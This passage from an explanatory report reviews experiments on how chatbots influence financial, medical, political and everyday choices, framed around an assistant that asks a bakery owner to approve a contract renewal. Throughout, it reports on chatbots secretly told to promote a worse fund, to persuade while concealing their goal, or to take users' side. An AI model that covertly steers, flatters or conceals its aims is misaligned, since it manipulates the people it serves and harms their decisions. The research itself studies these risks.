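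Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed such a task. Participants decided how much of an imaginary income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary stock index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests x units each time,

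final value = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth factor.

Both funds grow by the same factor, which depends only on the index, so growth can't change which one is better. With 50 units, fund A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 before growth, and fund B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. With 100 units, fund A gives 89.2 and fund B gives 91.2. Fund B becomes the better choice above about 67 units. Participants fixed the number of units before they saw the exact fees or received advice, so one fund was strictly better for each of them, regardless of how the market moved or how much risk they liked.

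Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. Others consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini that had hidden instructions to promote one of the funds, picked at random. When it promoted the better fund, 87% chose correctly, compared with only 34% when it promoted the worse one. The model identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to, so its bad recommendations weren't simply mistakes.

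These figures also show how well a person's approval indicates what is good for them. Suppose an assistant proposes the better fund to 100 people and the worse fund to another 100. At the rates in the experiment, 87 would accept the better fund and 66 the worse one. Only 57% of the approvals (87 of 153) would be for the better fund, a lower share than the 64% of people who chose it without advice.

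The chatbot achieved this even though its instructions limited each reply to three short sentences and participants most often sent it just one message. This weakens the sceptics' argument that approval requests are too short to have much influence. People steered toward the worse fund were nearly as satisfied with the advice (3.75 out of 5 on average) as people steered toward the better one (4.08).

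Some participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make people more sceptical, but it had no detectable effect.

| Adviser | Correct choices when promoting the better fund | Correct choices when promoting the worse fund | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
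| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87% | 34% | 53 points |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% | 55 points |
| Paid human adviser without training | 80% | 49% | 31 points |
| Paid professional adviser | 82% | 38% | 44 points |

A more specific disclosure might work better, since this one did not identify which fund would earn the bonus. But the specific labels in the book experiment didn't help much either.

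The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. Advisers without training influenced people considerably less than the chatbots did. In a smaller exploratory group of 200, professionals promoting the worse fund misled people almost as often as the chatbots did, and the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot causes many more mistakes than a professional with the same incentive, but a bank can offer a chatbot to millions of customers at little extra cost.

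The groups in the table took part on different days, so comparisons between advisers are somewhat less reliable. This doesn't affect the gaps, because the fund each adviser promoted was chosen at random within every group.

A more serious limitation is that mistakes cost participants little. Someone who invested 100 units each time lost an average of about 6p by choosing the worse fund, given the index's expected growth and the experiment's exchange rate, and few people would do careful arithmetic to save that much. The bakery owner could save 6% on a year's packaging by switching supplier, so a few minutes' checking would be worth more.

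Participants may also have known less about the task than their results suggest. Fund B was better for people who invested at least 67 units, and 88% of them chose it without advice. Only 28% of those who invested less correctly chose fund A. Many people in both groups probably just picked the lower percentage fee, as Greubel and colleagues acknowledge.

When the chatbot promoted the worse fund to the people who had invested more, their rate of correct choices fell to 48%. The researchers question whether financial literacy is enough to protect people from biased advice. But someone relying on a rule of thumb may give it up as soon as an adviser offers a reason to, while a business owner who has spent years ordering boxes may have firmer grounds for disagreeing with an assistant.

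### Chatbots with nothing to promote

The large effects came from chatbots with instructions to favour something, which most assistants don't have. An ordinary chatbot might still affect choices through the products it happens to mention. Zac and Gal (2025) tested this in *The price of advice*. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Participants used ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people toward more expensive products.

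People who used the chatbots spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the customised version, at over one euro on average, but the products bought had no better user ratings. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the chatbots' tendency to recommend established brands, whereas Amazon's search tends to favour best-sellers. If so, an ordinary chatbot can be biased toward more expensive products without anyone intending it. However, the groups were small, and user ratings may not reflect modest differences in quality.

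Other experiments with ordinary chatbots found no such clear shift in one direction. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), about 420 people decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. They donated £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, although the study can't rule out that the chatbot reduced donations by as much as £10.

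Participants found the chatbot's advice much more convincing than the human advice (d = 0.91), but advice that people rate as convincing doesn't necessarily change their decision. The chatbot's advice also mostly didn't reflect its own apparent preference. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to participants, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the model accommodating each person's point of view. A bakery owner who first sees the supplier contract in an approval request hasn't expressed a view, so the assistant has less to accommodate.

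Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied a wider range of choices with real payoffs. Their 1,500 participants did tasks such as investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot tended to agree with them, offering 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it.

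The chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. So ordinary chatbots can change choices too, though the change here was modest.

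The effect of an approval-seeking assistant on users' choices therefore depends largely on whether it has a reason to prefer one answer, such as a company's instruction to promote a partner's products or a tendency to favour whatever lets it finish the task. None of these experiments measured how strongly such a reason would affect the assistant's wording.

### Telling people what to do, or describing the situation

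The form of the advice may also matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read summaries of eight invented crisis-line calls about men with mental health emergencies, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

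Some participants also saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Some groups saw the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others saw a description that flagged the call for "risk of violence".

People who decided without AI showed no detectable bias against Black or Muslim men. When clinicians received instructions from the biased model, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The effects on non-experts were similar. When the same model gave descriptions instead, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a detectable bias.

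When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high as when it didn't. If 30% would otherwise have called, that increase would bring the share to about 55%. But a flag from the biased model had no detectable effect (0.87 times the odds).

Descriptions could still influence clinicians. A flag from the unbiased model multiplied their odds of calling the police by 1.6, compared with 2.7 for an instruction from the same model. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model raised its flag so often that clinicians stopped finding it reasonable. Descriptive wording may therefore have left them more room to use their own judgement.

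The instruction and the description also differed in more than wording. When the model detected no danger, people in the instruction groups read a recommendation to send medical help, while those in the description groups saw no flag. Part of the difference in results may come from the instruction groups always having a recommended action on the screen. The experiment dates from 2021, used a model far weaker than today's, and involved no real patients.

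Later medical studies suggest that withholding a recommendation has disadvantages. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI, which was not a language model, estimated the risk of death under different treatments by comparing each patient with similar past patients. Depending on their group, physicians saw one recommended treatment, several options to consider or a list of options to avoid.

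Physicians who saw one recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Always following the recommendations would have produced the best choice only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was bad, physicians often chose a similar but better treatment. A few said the AI had made them think harder about the case.

Physicians made the best choice 47.1% of the time without AI, and none of the three formats was reliably better. A list of options to avoid is still a kind of instruction, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict the findings of Adam and colleagues, but it does show that a less prescriptive format can be worse. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing a listed option fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

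*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in simulated decisions about life-saving treatment. An AI-generated synthesis of the patient's information did not detectably change accuracy, but adding recommendations improved decisions.

A list of possibilities from a language model may mislead people more than a single answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, when the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, physicians followed it in 63% to 80% of cases if the model also listed alternatives, but in only 25% to 31% if it gave a standard answer or explained its reasoning step by step. The model may have made different mistakes in each format, which would affect the comparison, but listing alternatives didn't make physicians sceptical of the leading diagnosis.

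A model can also influence people without recommending anything. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes conversations in which three language models discussed dilemmas with participants but left the decision to them. The participants' priorities among values still shifted, on average, in a common direction.

The bakery assistant's "Shall I renew for twelve months?" is closer to the instruction in the crisis-line experiment than to the flag, because it proposes a specific action. If the assistant instead described the situation and asked what the owner wanted to do, it would probably push the owner less toward renewal, but it would also be less helpful if renewal were the best choice. A description can also be slanted, as "They have been reliable" is.

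## Do AI-proposed options narrow what people consider?

AI help usually gives a person more options, but it can change the kind of options and tends to make different people's ideas more alike. Few experiments have measured the range of alternatives one person weighs before answering, which is what matters most for an approval request.

### More options, but of a different kind

The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial with 305 MBA students at INSEAD, reported in *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*. Students who had a language model's help came up with more alternatives for a company than students who worked alone. But students who used the model while they were still defining the company's problem showed less "strategic focus". Students who used it only afterwards, to generate and evaluate ideas, didn't show this drop.

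*LLMs in Strategic Decision Making* (Kim, Lin and Wu, 2024) is a registered plan for what appears to be the same trial. Students would read about a company with falling profits, explain the likely causes, list all the strategic options they could think of and pick the best. One group would have no AI, another would use a model for both the causes and the options, and a third only for the options.

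The term "strategic focus" isn't in the plan, but it fits one of the plan's measures, the number and share of a student's options that were strategic rather than operational. Two people who didn't know which group a student was in would classify the options. Roughly, a strategic option changes what a company does, and an operational one changes how well it does it. For a bakery, giving up wholesale to open a café would be strategic, while finding cheaper boxes would be operational.

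If strategic focus means the share of options that are strategic, it can fall without the student considering fewer strategic options. Suppose a student lists four options alone, three of them strategic (75%), and eight with AI, four of them strategic (50%). The share has fallen, but the student has one more strategic option. If only two of the eight were strategic, the student would have lost some of the more important ideas. Only this second case is narrowing, but the share falls in both.

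The researchers propose that the model's early description of the problem anchors the search that follows. If a user asks why a bakery is losing money, the model might list higher flour costs, ovens that stand idle in the afternoon and staff who keep leaving. Each cause suggests its own remedy, such as a cheaper mill, an afternoon bake or better pay. It's easy to add to this list without asking whether the bakery should be selling to supermarkets at all.

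The researchers inferred this explanation from the results, so the trial didn't test it. If the trial followed the registered plan, the students with early help also used the model for more of the task, and heavier use might matter more than timing. A fourth group that used the model only to define the problem would help separate the effects of timing and amount of use. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 among those who got help later.

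Anchoring could affect approval requests too, since the assistant has already defined the problem. The increase in alternatives is less likely to occur there, because the students had to list every option they could think of and the bakery owner doesn't have to.

An early description of the problem can also widen the search. *Discovering Alternative Strategies*, another INSEAD paper, reports four randomised experiments with 1,033 MBA students and executives and 1,000 managers. Frameworks, which are structured ways of breaking a decision down, led people to consider a broader set of strategies. The researchers think this is because frameworks show people which dimensions they can choose on and help them combine those dimensions into distinct alternatives.

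The bakery's owner has at least three things to decide about packaging: which supplier to use, how long to commit and whether to bargain over the price. Two options for each would give eight combinations, though some may not be available. The assistant's message presents one of them, plus the choice of letting the contract lapse. If the assistant named the three decisions, the owner might think of several of the missing combinations and would spend little more time reading.

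A longer list of options is not necessarily broader, because some options may repeat others. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* reports that AI-generated lists of objectives for a decision did well on several criteria, but that the models struggled to make them coherent and free of repetition. For example, "ask for a discount", "negotiate the price" and "request better terms" would count as three options but describe essentially the same action.

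### What comes to mind

In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant affects what people choose to say about themselves. They asked 200 people to introduce themselves to others, with sentence completions from a version of GPT-3 trained to favour one of three topics: interests, work or hospitality. The results suggest that such assistants may change what people talk about. The participants already knew about their own lives, so a suggestion may matter just by bringing one fact to mind before another. But someone who writes about work after a suggestion hasn't forgotten their hobbies, and the experiment doesn't show that they would overlook them when making a decision.

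Suggestions sway people less when they already have a clear favourite. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half got short suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instructions to favour either culture. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

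Most Indian participants kept to their own choices. None of them ended up writing about the first public figure the model suggested, and the differences in what they named were small:

| What Indian participants named | Without AI (24 people) | With AI (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi as favourite food | 0 | 3 |
| Christmas as favourite festival | 3 (13%) | 5 (14%) |
| An Indian public figure | 13 (54%) | 16 (44%) |

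With groups this small, chance could easily produce any of these differences, and Agarwal and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them.

The suggestions had a clearer effect on how people described their choices. Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without AI often mentioned its religious meaning and rituals of worship. Those who had suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which are common to many festivals. A program trained to identify the writer's country from the email was also less accurate when people wrote with AI. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 83% without AI and about 50% for guessing.

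Similarly, the bakery owner is unlikely to forget a strong preference for a particular supplier just because a message doesn't mention it, but may not remember the three late deliveries without a reminder. The Indian writers could also correct the model by typing a few more letters of the name they had in mind, after which its suggestions often improved. An owner who can only tap "renew" or "let it lapse" can't steer the assistant this way.

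### One person's range and a group's

Suppose ten bakery owners each think of three alternatives to renewing their contract, and their lists contain 15 different ideas between them. If all ten instead use the same five ideas from an assistant, each owner considers two more alternatives, but the number considered across the group falls from 15 to five.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of very short stories ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative on average, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

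Later work on other kinds of writing found similar results. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning (d = 0.44). Texts also became more similar within each country (d = 0.26 in India and 0.33 in the United States). AI moved Indians' writing toward that of unaided Americans (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' writing toward that of unaided Indians (d = 0.12).

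These results are less certain than they look, because the statistical tests treated pairs of texts as independent even though each text appears in many pairs. The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic, which gave 2,784 pairs from only 53 people in the groups without AI. Part of the increase must also come from shared wording, because the model supplied about half of its Indian users' text and two-fifths of its American users' text. People who use the same phrases may still have considered different things.

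*Reactive Writers* maps what nearly 1,300 people wrote about social media, placing sentences with similar meanings close together. Sentences by people who wrote alone are spread across the map, while those by users of the favourable and critical assistants cluster on opposite sides. The assistants' opposite slants explain some of this clustering, and the map can't show how many topics each person covered. In the interviews, one writer said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, and another said they would probably have given a different reason for calling social media harmful. The first writer gained topics and the second swapped one reason for another, but both ended up writing more like other users of the same assistant.

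The pattern may extend to what scientists choose to study. In an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who used AI tools were more productive, while the range of topics across science shrank. This is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would give, because scientists chose whether to use AI, and some topics suit it better than others.

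A bakery owner deciding about boxes needs a good range of options, and it does no harm if other owners have the same list. The range across all the owners matters when that list leaves something out. Owners who think for themselves will overlook different things, so one can mention a rival supplier that another has missed. If they all rely on an assistant that leaves out that supplier, there may be nobody to mention it.

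Most research on AI and ideas doesn't show what people themselves consider. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies. In 46 of them the model alone produced the ideas, and people contributed their own in only 15. Those 46 studies can show how varied a model's ideas are, but not which ideas a person would have had without it.

### When AI widens the search

People often narrow a search themselves before any AI answers. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms people chose to type into a search engine leaned to one side, and the terms tended to match what they already believed. For example, someone who thinks caffeine is unhealthy is more likely to search for its risks.

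A chatbot's answers to one-sided questions also have one-sided effects on readers' beliefs. In one experiment, 774 people were randomly assigned to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Their beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the query, by about 0.5 standard deviations for nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime rates. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, so a brief mention of an alternative may do little to offset text that otherwise supports one side.

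In another of these studies, 346 students in the Netherlands searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

But a system can answer more broadly than the user asks. The researchers built two chatbots and had 793 people ask one of them how age affects mental abilities. One chatbot gave the most relevant answer, and the other covered pros, cons and several perspectives within the same limit of about 250 words. People who got the broad answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

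A more positive view isn't necessarily more accurate. A study of 751 people provides better evidence that a broader range of information helps people reconsider. Participants reported their beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. Their earlier beliefs predicted their later ones somewhat less strongly when the researchers gave them a balanced search term than when they chose their own.

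Leaving people to broaden the search themselves worked less well. A second search made no detectable difference. Asking people beforehand to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs roughly halved the gap between those assigned to search for benefits and those assigned to search for risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. By analogy, listing the alternatives in an approval request should work better than asking "Have you considered other options?" Leung and Urminsky could instruct their chatbot to be broad, but in an approval request the assistant writes the list, and an assistant that favours renewal may choose weak alternatives.

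A proposed list is most useful to people who would struggle to produce their own. In *Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline in Decision Making*, Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues (2025) asked 56 younger adults (average age 21) and 74 older adults (average age 74) to pick a song for a road trip and another for a journey into space. Participants first had five minutes to write down songs from memory and choose one. They then chose from five songs that GPT-4o had picked to match their stated tastes, and could ask for more if they liked none of them.

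Both age groups found it easier to choose from the AI's list than from memory, and were about as satisfied with the result. Among older adults choosing from memory, those who recalled fewer songs found choosing harder and were less satisfied. Neither relationship was detectable when they used the AI's list. Five sensible options would give more choice to someone who can recall only two songs, or to a bakery owner with a queue at the counter.

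The AI's list always came second, so some of the ease may have come from practice. Participants could also play the suggested songs, whereas in the first round they had to rely on memory, without the internet. There was also no reason for the model to favor one song over another. Ishibashi and colleagues did find one sign that a ready-made list can disappoint people with good ideas of their own. Younger adults who had recalled more songs for the space journey were less satisfied with their choice from the AI's list (a correlation of −0.34). They tested many correlations, so this one may be due to chance.

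### What a missing option costs

When an assistant recommends a poor option from a visible list, the person can still see the better one. When the better one isn't listed, even a perfect comparison of the listed options can't recover it. For someone who chooses the best option on the list,

loss = value of the best available option − value of the best listed option.

Suppose the bakery's boxes would cost £10,000 a year after renewal, and the rival would supply the same boxes for £9,400. The owner loses £600 by renewing, however carefully they weigh renewal against letting the contract lapse, but avoids the loss if they think of the rival unprompted. If an assistant omits such an option from one answer in five, and the owner thinks of it only half the time, the average loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × £600 = £60 per request.

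This loss won't show up in records of past approvals. Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, which assumes those people considered the alternatives. *Choice via AI* (2026) mathematically models someone who follows recommendations from an adviser that may misread the situation or have different preferences. Such an adviser's recommendations can still pass economists' usual test of rationality, which roughly requires that someone who picks A when B is available doesn't pick B from another list that includes A. A year of consistent approvals might therefore reflect the assistant's preferences rather than the owner's.

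Satisfaction scores have the same weakness, because people can rate only what they know about. The owner who renews gets sturdy boxes most mornings and has no reason to complain. In the chatbot experiment by Leung and Urminsky, people rated the narrow and broad answers as about equally useful and relevant, even though the answers left them with different beliefs. The song experiment can't show whether the AI's list left out a song someone would have liked better, because nobody rated the songs that weren't on it.

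People may even be more satisfied with a shorter list. *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) describes how satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, as the effort of comparing them grows faster than the benefit of having more. An assistant that cut twelve suppliers to four could therefore earn better ratings while dropping the best supplier, and a company that tuned it to maximise those ratings would have no way of noticing the omission.

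To measure the loss, researchers could show owners the rival's offer after they had approved the renewal and let them change their minds. The share who switched would be a minimum estimate, because some people stick with a decision they have already made. A second group that saw the offer from the start would show how many owners would have chosen it if the assistant had listed it.

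## How large and lasting the influence is, and whether knowing about it protects people

A chatbot that spends a whole conversation arguing a point can change opinions substantially, but one that argued covertly during everyday use had almost no effect over eight weeks. Most of the change from a single conversation fades within months. Some warnings have cut a chatbot's influence by a quarter to a half, while others have made no detectable difference.

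### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and had them all use a chatbot for eight weeks. The researchers designed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of those groups then each had a single openly persuasive conversation.

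The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert chatbot produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21. If the groups were about the same size, the covert result is compatible with no effect and also with a true effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, which would still be less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

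The small average doesn't necessarily mean that people resisted the covert arguments. It includes everyone who had the covert chatbot, even those who never mentioned the policy to it:

average shift = share of people who met the arguments × average shift among them.

If a covert argument is as persuasive as the open conversation, an average shift of 0.034 would mean that only about 9% of people encountered one (0.034 / 0.36). If early shifts faded before the final survey and only 40% of each survived, the share would be about 24%. But if nearly everyone encountered the arguments, each person moved by only about 0.04, so the arguments were weak or people resisted them. Low exposure seems more likely, because most people have little reason to discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot. In that case, it hardly matters whether users noticed the slant.

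Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the study found that political chatbots have limited real-world impact because few people can be persuaded to talk to them. The bakery owner receives every approval request, so the only possible protection is at the second step, where the owner may not accept the message.

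The size of the influence also depends on how hard the model argues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* tested models that simply provided information and ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as important.

A model can still persuade people while hiding its aim, however. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) instructed a chatbot to persuade people with facts and conceal that goal. One short conversation shifted views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, even though participants knew the chatbot represented a campaign for the policy. An assistant that leans slightly toward renewal might therefore have little effect on the bakery owner, while one instructed to secure renewals could have a large effect.

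### What a whole conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes and rated it again.

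AI moved ratings about 13 points more than a neutral conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and ordinary people 4.7. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Practising against the AI raised the debaters' effect only to 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

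The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied.

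This supports the sceptics' point that approval requests are brief. But even the restricted AI moved opinions by nearly 10 points over about six exchanges. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages, depending on the model, which implies that one message still moved people by about seven points.

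In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with a neutral conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 7p. This shows that AI can change actions as well as opinions, at least when little money is involved. However, in their study of petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated.

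### Settled opinions and new questions

People's opinions of famous politicians seem fairly hard to change. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, six-minute conversations before the 2024 US election moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Harris, and Harris supporters just over two points toward Trump. The website Brewminate reports average shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland, and 10 to 14 points on legalising psychedelic drugs in the United States. American voters had heard a great deal about both candidates and probably much less about psychedelics policy.

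People who already have an opinion can still be persuaded. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders.

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who knew nothing about a topic were not clearly easier to influence. The researchers chose obscure political topics, and more than half the participants said they had known nothing about them beforehand. When the researchers analyzed only those participants, the results were similar, except that biased models no longer had a detectable effect on Republicans, which could be due to the smaller sample.

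People without a firm view can be led in either direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. Models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. That safeguard would help less in the bakery, where the assistant's message contains no false statement. An owner who has never thought about monthly contracts might be easy to lead toward or away from one.

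### How long the change lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained about a month after conversations with GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among the 2,782 who answered the attitude questions, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, people who had talked to AI or a canvasser were no more generous than the control group with a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

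Together, these results suggest that most of the shift fades early and a small part lasts. If 40% of the shift survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and topics.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI can also reduce people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. Models instructed to strengthen people's views showed no sign of doing so. Similarly, an assistant might more easily make a business owner doubt a trusted supplier than make the owner more loyal.

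A temporary shift in opinion can still have lasting consequences. If the bakery owner signs a twelve-month contract, it will probably outlast the opinion that led to it. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of a conversation promoting a conspiracy theory. Seeing the rival's price a month later might likewise change the owner's mind, but the owner would still be bound by the contract.

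Frequent requests might also renew the effect before it fades. The eight-week experiment found no sign of a large build-up, but it barely tested repetition if few people saw the covert arguments even once.

### Telling people that a model is biased

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot more when they think it is biased against their party. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most economists reject, for example that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without deception.

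Beforehand, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. A second group read a stronger version that included true details about the political donations of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. A third group read only that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts, and a control group read nothing.

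Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale in the control group, 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The partisan warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, both significantly more than the general warning did. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they weren't ignoring it.

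This protection had a drawback. The chatbot was correcting mistakes, so people who resisted it were more likely to keep a belief that economists consider wrong. The stronger warning also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots generally (d = 0.10), and people who become suspicious of everything a chatbot tells them may reject good advice as well as bad.

Other teams tested different warnings. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model that usually argued against their view. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two disclosures among 1,500 British adults. One identified the chatbot as AI, and the other also quoted its instructions, including one to conceal its goal.

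In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied flattery by having 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Participants then rated how right they had been in the conflict and how willing they were to make amends.

| Experiment | What people learned | When they saw it | Effect on the AI's influence |
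|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI leans toward the opposing party | Before | Reduced by 23% to 28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | Someone can prompt an AI to persuade or manipulate | Before | Reduced by 46% |
| Orchinik and Rand | The same, plus the side this AI would argue for | Before | No detectable further reduction |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | Before and during | No detectable reduction |
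| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus its goal and instructions | Before and during | Reduced by about half |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The AI may agree with you even when you are wrong | During | No detectable reduction |

People can recognise that a chatbot is biased and still be influenced by it. The people whom Ibrahim and colleagues warned about flattery trusted the chatbot less and considered it less objective than people who weren't warned. But they felt about as sure that they had been right, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The warning could still have had a small benefit, because the plausible range for its effect on how right people felt includes a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations.

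### Why some warnings work

Labels that only identify a chatbot as AI probably fail because people already know. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they had talked to an AI, with or without the label. But lack of awareness can't fully explain the influence. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which written messages shifted views by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as written by AI or by a human expert made no difference, even though most participants believed the labels.

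Knowing that a message comes from AI may even make people less resistant to it. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed topics such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People argued less with the supposed AI and were more persuaded by it, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade an AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also reports that people were more open to opposing views when they thought the message came from AI.

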